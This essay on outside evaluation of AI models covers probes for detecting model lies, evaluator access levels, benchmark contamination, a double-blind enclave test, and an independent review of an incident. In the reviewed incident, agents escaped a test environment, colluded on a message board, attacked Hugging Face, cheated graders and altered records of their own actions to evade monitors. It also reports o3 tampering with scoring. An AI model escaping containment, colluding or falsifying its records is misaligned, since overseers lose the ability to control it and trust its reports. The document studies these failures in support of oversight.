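Because an assessor doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without further training, on three other kinds of lie from the benchmark. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks only whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model denies knowing it. In the second, the user asks for the answer as a single letter, and the model deliberately gives a wrong one. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of how it normally does, for example as selfish instead of supportive.

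With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The table gives the scores with 3,000 replies, averaged over probes of different sizes. The benchmark had too few suitable examples to test every model on every kind of lie.

| Unfamiliar lie | Model | Reply text only | All layers in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | Llama | 0.54 | 0.56 |
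| | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gives the wrong letter | Llama | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Misdescribes itself | Llama | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Gemma | 0.65 | 0.79 |

A score below 0.5 means that the probe rated honest replies as more suspicious than lies. With full access, the probes for Llama and Mistral still did no better than chance when the model gave a wrong letter, although full access appears to improve the score in every row. They scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, with an intermediate level of access that included the word probabilities but not the activations. Adding the activations brought them back down to chance.

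Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 replies also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level of access that included activations, while the score on familiar lies kept rising.

The probe had probably learned, in part, to recognise a model that has been told to lie. Activations contain plenty of information about that instruction, and a probe given more activations can fit it more closely, but this helps little when a model lies for another reason. This explanation fits the smaller drop for Llama's probe on false self-descriptions, where some of the instructions also told the model to lie.

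Activations helped a great deal in detecting unfamiliar lies with Qwen. But a probe that scores 0.99 in its developer's own tests may do no better than chance on a different kind of lie, and the assessor would have no way of knowing.

The study has other limits. Two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used a benchmark instead of a live audit. The probes could read activations, but they could not alter them, search the training data or fine-tune the model. The experiment therefore did not test the main reason Casper and colleagues gave in 2024 for wanting deeper access, which is that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

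### What evaluators get in practice

Evaluators of new commercial models can rarely choose their level of access the way researchers can with open models. In 2025, METR had access to early versions of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. OpenAI (2025) says in its report on the two models that it also gave METR some internal test results and helped METR interpret them.

METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by replacing the timer. METR could detect this cheating from the model's actions. It saw no sign in the outputs that o3 was also deliberately hiding some of its ability, but warned that such hiding would not necessarily show up there. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require analysing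 the model's internal reasoning. The summary also says that tests of a finished model give only limited assurance, and suggests testing models during development as well.

In June 2026, METR got more access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It had the model's unedited written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

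This is a real improvement, but it is still black-box access. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme that covers information and time as well as access to the model, because an evaluator with the right access may still know too little about the model or have too few days to use it. They combine access and information into three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice:

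| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries | The model's standing instructions; a list of safeguards | A minor update or a model of low risk |
| 2 | Word probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | The share of hazardous material in the training data; how the developer ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
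| 3 | All activations and gradients, with freedom to change how fine-tuning works | The full make-up of the data; complete internal test reports | A radical jump, or a release that depends on the result |

The second level of access can save work, for example by letting an evaluator see the probability of each possible next word. To be 95 per cent confident that a model gives a dangerous one-word answer less than once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 harmless ones in a row (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the rate from a single run. The saving is smaller for long answers, because the model could express the same dangerous advice in many ways.

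Charnock and colleagues base their levels of access on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not run an experiment to measure how much each level adds. Their evidence on time is more concrete. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the EU code's 20 business days. In three weeks or less, they say, evaluators can usually apply only the tests they already have. Evaluators seldom have time to design new tests or repeat those that failed, so giving them access to the model's activations for a week might achieve very little.

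Longer access also burdens the developer. Its staff have to supervise the work, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version.

### Which questions need the developer's secrets

These results weaken the confidentiality objection most where an assessor wants to measure what a model does on average. A developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets for a fairness audit conducted through queries. But it does have to allow enough queries, and per-account limits might stop an assessor from reaching 10,000. Protecting its weights would be a weak reason for a developer to refuse to lift such a limit.

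Lie detection is an intermediate case and may need little disclosure. For each reply, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over the words and compressed the result from several thousand numbers to 256. A simple statistical test on the uncompressed numbers did only slightly better. A developer could compute the 256 numbers on its own servers and send the assessor nothing else from inside the model.

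Compression would also defeat the simplest way of working out the model's width, because at most 256 lists of 256 numbers can be linearly independent, and the four models in the study had widths between 5,120 and 8,192. The researchers compressed the activations to keep their probes small, not to protect secrets, so someone would still have to test whether other details leak. The assessor would also need some assurance that the numbers came from the right model and the right reply.

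Developers sometimes offer a yes-or-no assurance instead. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement exposes almost nothing, but the evaluator has to trust the company. METR's experience also suggests that an evaluator can see sensitive material without publishing it. Lucas Sato listed what METR removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said that the removals did not affect the conclusions.

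Other questions cannot be answered from outputs at all. In the manipulation experiment, no number of yes-or-no decisions could reveal a dishonest developer. Outputs also can't show whether test questions were in the training data or what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers who refuse access for these purposes are in effect asking the public to leave these questions unanswered.

Developers can fairly reply that access to activations doesn't guarantee an answer. In 2026, interpretability tools could give an investigator useful leads but couldn't certify that a model was free of hidden faults. They found some planted behaviours, missed others, and occasionally made the investigation worse. A developer could therefore reasonably ask assessors to show that a method works on open models with known faults before they use it on the developer's models. Demanding near-certainty would be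 less reasonable, because the queries that developers prefer wouldn't meet that standard either.

Brundage and colleagues describe a similar limit for whole audits. Only the highest of their four levels of assurance would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible, for both organisational and technical reasons, and recommended the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Even that level would require more access to confidential information than the best audits had at the time.

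## The double-blind test of a Google model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test one of its commercial models. Google could not see the test questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The two sides put the questions and weights into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The partners called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. Here "double-blind" means only that neither side sees what the other wants to hide, unlike in a medical trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. Google knew about the test and supplied the model.

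### Evaluators have secrets too

The confidentiality objection is about what developers could lose, but evaluators can also lose something. Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation cannot work properly without mutual privacy, meaning protection for both sides. A mutual privacy problem arises when each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer has no direct need to read the questions, but it wants to know that evaluators are keeping to the agreed limits and handling its information securely, and the easiest way to check is to watch what they do. When evaluators query a model through the developer's own interface, the developer receives every question anyway. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep this data, but an evaluator can't verify the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning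 test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. If a developer knows that the score depends only on how many real cases of fraud a model catches, it can raise the score by making the model flag more of everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs. The emission controls worked less well on the road than in the test. An AI developer would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

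There are two reasonable objections to so much secrecy. The first is that the public should be able to judge the quality of the tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators instead, and that tests without security implications could be more open. The second is that developers know their models best. After an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

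### What leaked questions do to a score

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memorised answers can raise a model's score. The researchers trained small models from scratch on ordinary text, to which they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the whole gain disappeared, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

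These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. The larger models gained more from the same number of copies, though training on more fresh text reduced the effect.

Rewording a leaked test does not always remove the advantage of having seen it. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that the task did not contain, so a model that had never seen the fact could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, and most of the gain remained after rewording. The results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, probably because Singh's models had learned a fact that the reworded task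 still required, not the text of a solution.

Commercial developers' models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four public base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after answering. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. In this way, it reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

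ERNIE's average over 20 tests was 85.17, the highest of the four models. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, it fell to 68.55, the lowest. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But a buyer who chose ERNIE for its average would have relied on a score that partly reflected memorized questions.

Keeping questions secret would not stop every kind of score inflation, because a developer can train a model on similar problems without seeing the real ones. When researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, the success rate of one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

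A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good but chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

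None of these studies found a developer training on questions that an evaluator had sent it in confidence. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, because developers receive the prompts that users send to their models. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent in an experiment, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. An evaluator's questions would therefore be valuable to a developer that kept them, whether or not it meant to use them.

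An outsider also cannot easily discover a leak afterwards. Singh points out that developers seldom disclose all their training data, that searches for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations, and that later training can hide the traces. Preventing the leak is better if the cost is reasonable.

### How an enclave keeps a secret

The owner of an ordinary computer can read whatever the computer processes. An enclave prevents this by encrypting everything in its memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

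Encryption is not enough, because the software inside the enclave could itself send the data somewhere else. Users therefore need to know exactly which software is running. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Google test, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe how a chip can provide this evidence, called attestation:

- As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
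- The chip signs the fingerprints with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that vouch for the key.
- The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It also sends a random number that the chip must include in its reply, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

If the software's source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, users can rebuild it to work out the expected fingerprints themselves and compare. If the fingerprints differ, someone has substituted other software.

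The guarantee still depends on trust in the chip. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to conspire to break it, so it is strong only for users who think this unlikely. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that enclaves typically give limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware.

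### The test, step by step

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google described in 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, the lead author of the framework that sorts audits into four assurance levels. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from a reserve, which no model had ever processed, for AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

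OpenMined, a non-profit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
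3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side sends its code and its secrets to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
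7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

In its test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with its observations and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*.

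This could make it harder for a developer to fix the problems an evaluator finds. If Google learned only that its model sometimes gave dangerous advice about chemicals, it would have to search for the fault on its own. An evaluator could show Google a few of the prompts its model failed and retire them from the test, which is easier with a large reserve of prompts like AILuminate's.

### Approving code that one cannot read

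An enclave is simplest to use when both sides can read the whole program. Two millionaires might want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, announces who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the enclave's fingerprint and sends in a number.

A model test is harder because the programs may be secret too. The code that runs a model can reveal its architecture, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret program consists of ordinary steps from public software libraries, such as adding or multiplying lists of numbers. Only how the developer combines these steps is secret, so each side may black out parts of its code if every step in those parts is on an agreed list of harmless operations. A program called syft-restrict checks this.

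A hidden passage of the developer's code might add and multiply a thousand times in an order that only the developer knows. The evaluator still knows that none of those steps can open a network connection, so the passage cannot send the prompts to the developer. If the evaluator is to receive the result of its own hidden code, that code needs a stricter list of permitted operations, because it might otherwise copy some of the weights into the result.

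The list restricts where data can go, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code runs the model the same way in the test as in public use. A developer could in principle use permitted arithmetic to make the model more cautious during the test.

### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite relies on Google's own versions of some operations, and the partners decided that replacing them all with public ones would take too much engineering. As a result, they could not inspect every part of the code or check it against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

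The partners also relied on Google to check the enclave. Google publishes the expected fingerprints for the enclave's operating system, and the source code is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because Google uses private signing keys to build it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Anyone who trusts an enclave assumes that the cloud company has little reason to conspire against its customers, but in this test the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test and physically controlled the machines.

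In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to cheat deliberately and with some skill to see them. The setup is still much better than sending Google readable prompts, and it probably rules out most accidental leaks. There is no sign that Google tried to look. But if a test could keep a valuable product off the market, the evaluator would want a different company to run the enclave and verify it.

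The partners showed that the method could work but published no safety score for Gemini, so the public did not learn how the model performed. Half of the technical report's 30 authors listed Google as an employer or affiliation, which is another reason to have someone else repeat the test. Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for the work. The institute refuses cash from leading AI developers, but several of them, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free.

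The test was also limited in size, because the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone, and some of the most powerful models need several terabytes of memory. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of the exchanges, even if the data were encrypted. *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May that current enclaves were typically unsuitable for running such models at scale. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters of encrypted chips.

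### The 2024 trial and the cost in people's time

OpenMined had already tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. Both sides used public material in place of real secrets, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model standing in for Anthropic's | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
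| Test material | Five rows of a public set of biology questions | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Verification of the enclave | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Secrecy of the code | None; the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture | Partial; neither side had to reveal everything |

The later test was far more realistic, and it showed that Google's security and legal staff would allow a real model into an enclave. But the 2024 arrangement was better in one respect. Microsoft and NVIDIA were third parties, so neither the developer nor the evaluator had to rely on the other to verify the enclave.

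Computing power is a small part of what the test requires. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5 per cent, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its own chip, not from the Gemini test. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, but did not report how long these took.

In the 2024 trial, with everyone on the same call, the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on a test and run it. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent. People spent almost all the time reading and approving things, even though the test had only five questions and the model had no secrets. Participants asked for something as simple as the padlock symbol that shows a website's connection is secure.

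Some of this work should be easier in later tests, since two organisations could reuse a contract and much of the approved code. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still named efficiency as the obstacle to using enclaves for frontier models. For a model that fits on one chip, however, the paperwork now seems to be the larger problem.

### What an enclave could and could not carry

An enclave is best suited to a test whose steps both sides can fix in advance, such as a list of secret questions with clear scoring rules. It helps most when the questions themselves are dangerous or classified. For example, a government could ask a model about pathogens or attack methods without showing its questions to the company.

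When evaluators only send queries to a model, an enclave helps them more than the developer, because the weights would have stayed on the developer's servers anyway. The developer mainly gains a more credible score, but it gains more when evaluators want to look inside the model. Some evaluators ask for the weights so that they can read or alter the model's activations. An approved program could do this in an enclave and release only the agreed results. The lie detector of Goyal, Cen and Ho lacks assurance that the developer computed the 256 numbers per reply honestly, and attested code could also provide much of that assurance. The Gemini pilot did not try this.

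An enclave could also check for contamination directly. The evaluator would put in its secret questions, the developer would put in its training data, and a program would count the matches. Neither side would have to show its material to the other. Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the developer supplied all the data. If a developer left out the file with the leaked questions, the program would run correctly and still find no matches.

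The same problem applies to the model. An enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights in the test, but that doesn't show that customers get the same weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose extending attestation to the public service, so that users can verify that they are talking to the model that passed. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of this kind as feasible with current methods. Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret inputs. It requires less trust in the chip, but such proofs have usually taken at least thousands of times longer than the computation they check. Researchers have been making them faster.

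Long tests of AI agents would be awkward to run in an enclave. In the UK institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent about 15 hours attacking a simulated company network. An enclave would have to contain the whole network or connect to it from inside, and each connection would be a possible route for a leak. Isaac and colleagues nevertheless expect cybersecurity to be an important use of double-blind tests. This seems plausible for written questions and short tasks, but less so for an exercise as large as Zero Energy.

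This setup is even less suited to open-ended investigation. An investigator who notices something odd wants to try an unplanned analysis. Sending new prompts through an approved program is easy, but a new method needs new code, which both sides have to review. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 50 new analyses would take more than 22 hours of joint approval. The developer would also see each new line of inquiry before it began, unless the evaluator blacked it out, and could refuse the ones it disliked. That would be a serious defect in an inspection by the European Commission, for example, where the developer is not supposed to have a veto.

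Some questions are about the company's conduct over months of training. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects some models to show signs of scheming partway through training and then lose or hide them before the final version. An enclave could run tests on the intermediate versions. It could also search training records, but only those the developer chose to provide, and it couldn't detect whether someone had written them afterwards.

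Interviews can't take place in an enclave. To find out why managers approved a release, auditors have to question them, read what they wrote at the time and ask about whatever is missing. For this work, the developer still has to rely on the auditors' discretion and a confidentiality agreement.

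## The outside review of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to its offices to read the agents' records and question its staff. They saw far more confidential material than evaluators of a new model usually do. But OpenAI could cut any non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

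### Why OpenAI brought in outsiders

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Most ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Without being told to, they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

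Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Within days, AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

METR, meanwhile, called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the developer's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted them to find out what "motives" led an agent to misbehave and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

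OpenAI did not have to invite outside reviewers, so it could largely set its own terms. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger compulsory reporting under California's AI safety law, SB 53, which requires reports only for a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

### Six days at OpenAI

The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The reviewers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days.

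The reviewers made the extra visits because they kept asking whether they had seen enough. OpenAI had first given them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. On the second visit, the reviewers drew 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for their authors, finding three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity.

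OpenAI then supplied transcripts for nearly all the agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably identified the agent behind another six. If the transcripts had included the agents behind only 95 per cent of the messages, the chance of a result this good would have been less than 4 per cent.

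The fuller data changed the findings. The reviewers discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully altered the record of their own actions. If they had published after the first or second visit, as they had offered to do, they would have missed this.

### What the reviewers concluded

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary:

| Question | Answer | Main uncertainty |
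|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The research model (about 95 per cent of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5 per cent) | Other models may have played a small part |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym tasks by one specified route only | Agents may also have treated one another's messages as instructions |
| What did they do, and when? | They set up the main message board on 8 July, found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, and mostly stopped on 12 July | The reviewers reconstructed the times, a few of which may be hours out |
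| How did they reason? | Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help them or other agents cheat | An AI model classified the motives, and the reviewers had little time to check |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks; about 7 per cent of transcripts contained altered records | The alterations they found were small tests, and they may have missed subtler ones |
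| Did they collaborate? | Yes; about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | A small part of the communication happened elsewhere |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; many tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat | The share of impossible tasks, 30 to 40 per cent, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators |

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations.

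The reviewers are surest about the scale of the collaboration, which they could check against the messages. They are less sure about motives and concealment, because no one could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

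This is an awkward weakness in an independent review, and secrecy may have made it harder to avoid. OpenAI was very unlikely to let the reviewers send its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's servers for analysis. But the reviewers could have used a model with public weights, running on OpenAI's machines, for a second analysis without exposing the transcripts to anyone else.

### What they could not investigate

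The reviewers could not question the research model or run new tests on it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just broken out of a test environment was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the reviewers could read what the agents had done without being able to change the circumstances and see whether they would do it again. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in another situation.

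The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. (An offer to host outside evaluators permanently came later.) OpenAI at first told them that assembling everything they wanted would take too long, but later supplied most of it. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate. How the behaviour arose in training was half of what METR had wanted investigators to find out. OpenAI did not explain the omission in its public summary of the incident.

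The review began with 26 June because, according to OpenAI, an agent first gained administrator access to a service in its research environment that day. It ended with 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These limits are reasonable for a study of that attack, but they left out two important episodes. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. No outsider examined the 19 July episode, although one group of agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to sell.

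### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The reviewers and OpenAI exchanged drafts between 1 and 24 August. OpenAI also commented on matters such as structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response.

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, the length of the transcripts, the agents' computing budgets, and technical details of its test environment. The usual reason was intellectual property.

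The reviewers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because a developer that cut an embarrassing finding would have had to accept a public note that something important was missing. Readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what is important.

The cuts to the extracts are the hardest to justify on commercial grounds. A competitor could learn from a large collection of a model's raw reasoning, but probably not much from another 70 short passages. The removed information about training could be more useful to a competitor, but it could also help readers understand the incident, and they cannot tell how much is missing.

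METR depends on good relations with developers, and the reviewers also admit they worried that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and negotiation, though they stand by their conclusions. They praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. One reader disagreed in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blaming OpenAI, not the reviewers, for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, which can compel companies to hand over evidence and decides what its own reports conclude.

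### Two accounts of the same events

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the findings. OpenAI had seen the reviewers' drafts, but the reviewers did not see its report before publication.

The two accounts agree on the main events, the models involved and the role of impossible tasks. OpenAI added that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did Cotra (2026) in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay that gives her personal views.

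The accounts differ most on three points.

In July, OpenAI said that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to their tasks, and in August it still described the search for solutions as a main cause. It also acknowledged that many agents already had the right answer and kept going because they thought the scoring program would reject it. The reviewers give this second motive more weight. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference affects the remedy, because removing impossible tasks would give agents less reason to steal answers but would not necessarily stop an agent that had learned to deceive whatever was grading it.

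*Altered records.* OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had changed the record of an action, and they believed that these were the real transcripts, not copies that the agents could edit. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, but neither side explains the discrepancy, although the reviewers sent OpenAI a draft a week before both reports came out. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI plans to rely heavily on automated monitoring. However, the reviewers found no evidence that agents were manipulating their written reasoning, which is what the new monitors mainly read.

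OpenAI quoted several agents that refused to take part and concluded that some ethical boundaries could remain active. The reviewers also found such refusals, but measured how rare they were. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Their search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily have overestimated how often the agents held back.

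The public must rely on OpenAI's own account of the subjects that were closed to the reviewers. Some of what the company disclosed is unflattering. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

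OpenAI also used an automated monitor, which it had improved with hindsight, to search the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. An outsider could have checked a sample of the monitor's classifications on OpenAI's premises and reported only whether the published trend was right, without revealing how the company trains its models.

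### Apollo Research's proposal to assess training runs

After reading both reports, Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency services office on AI, called for a "third-party deep dive" into these training findings. According to MINT Research, he linked to Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessments of training runs, published on 5 July, before the break-in. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, posted the same text on LessWrong as *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026).

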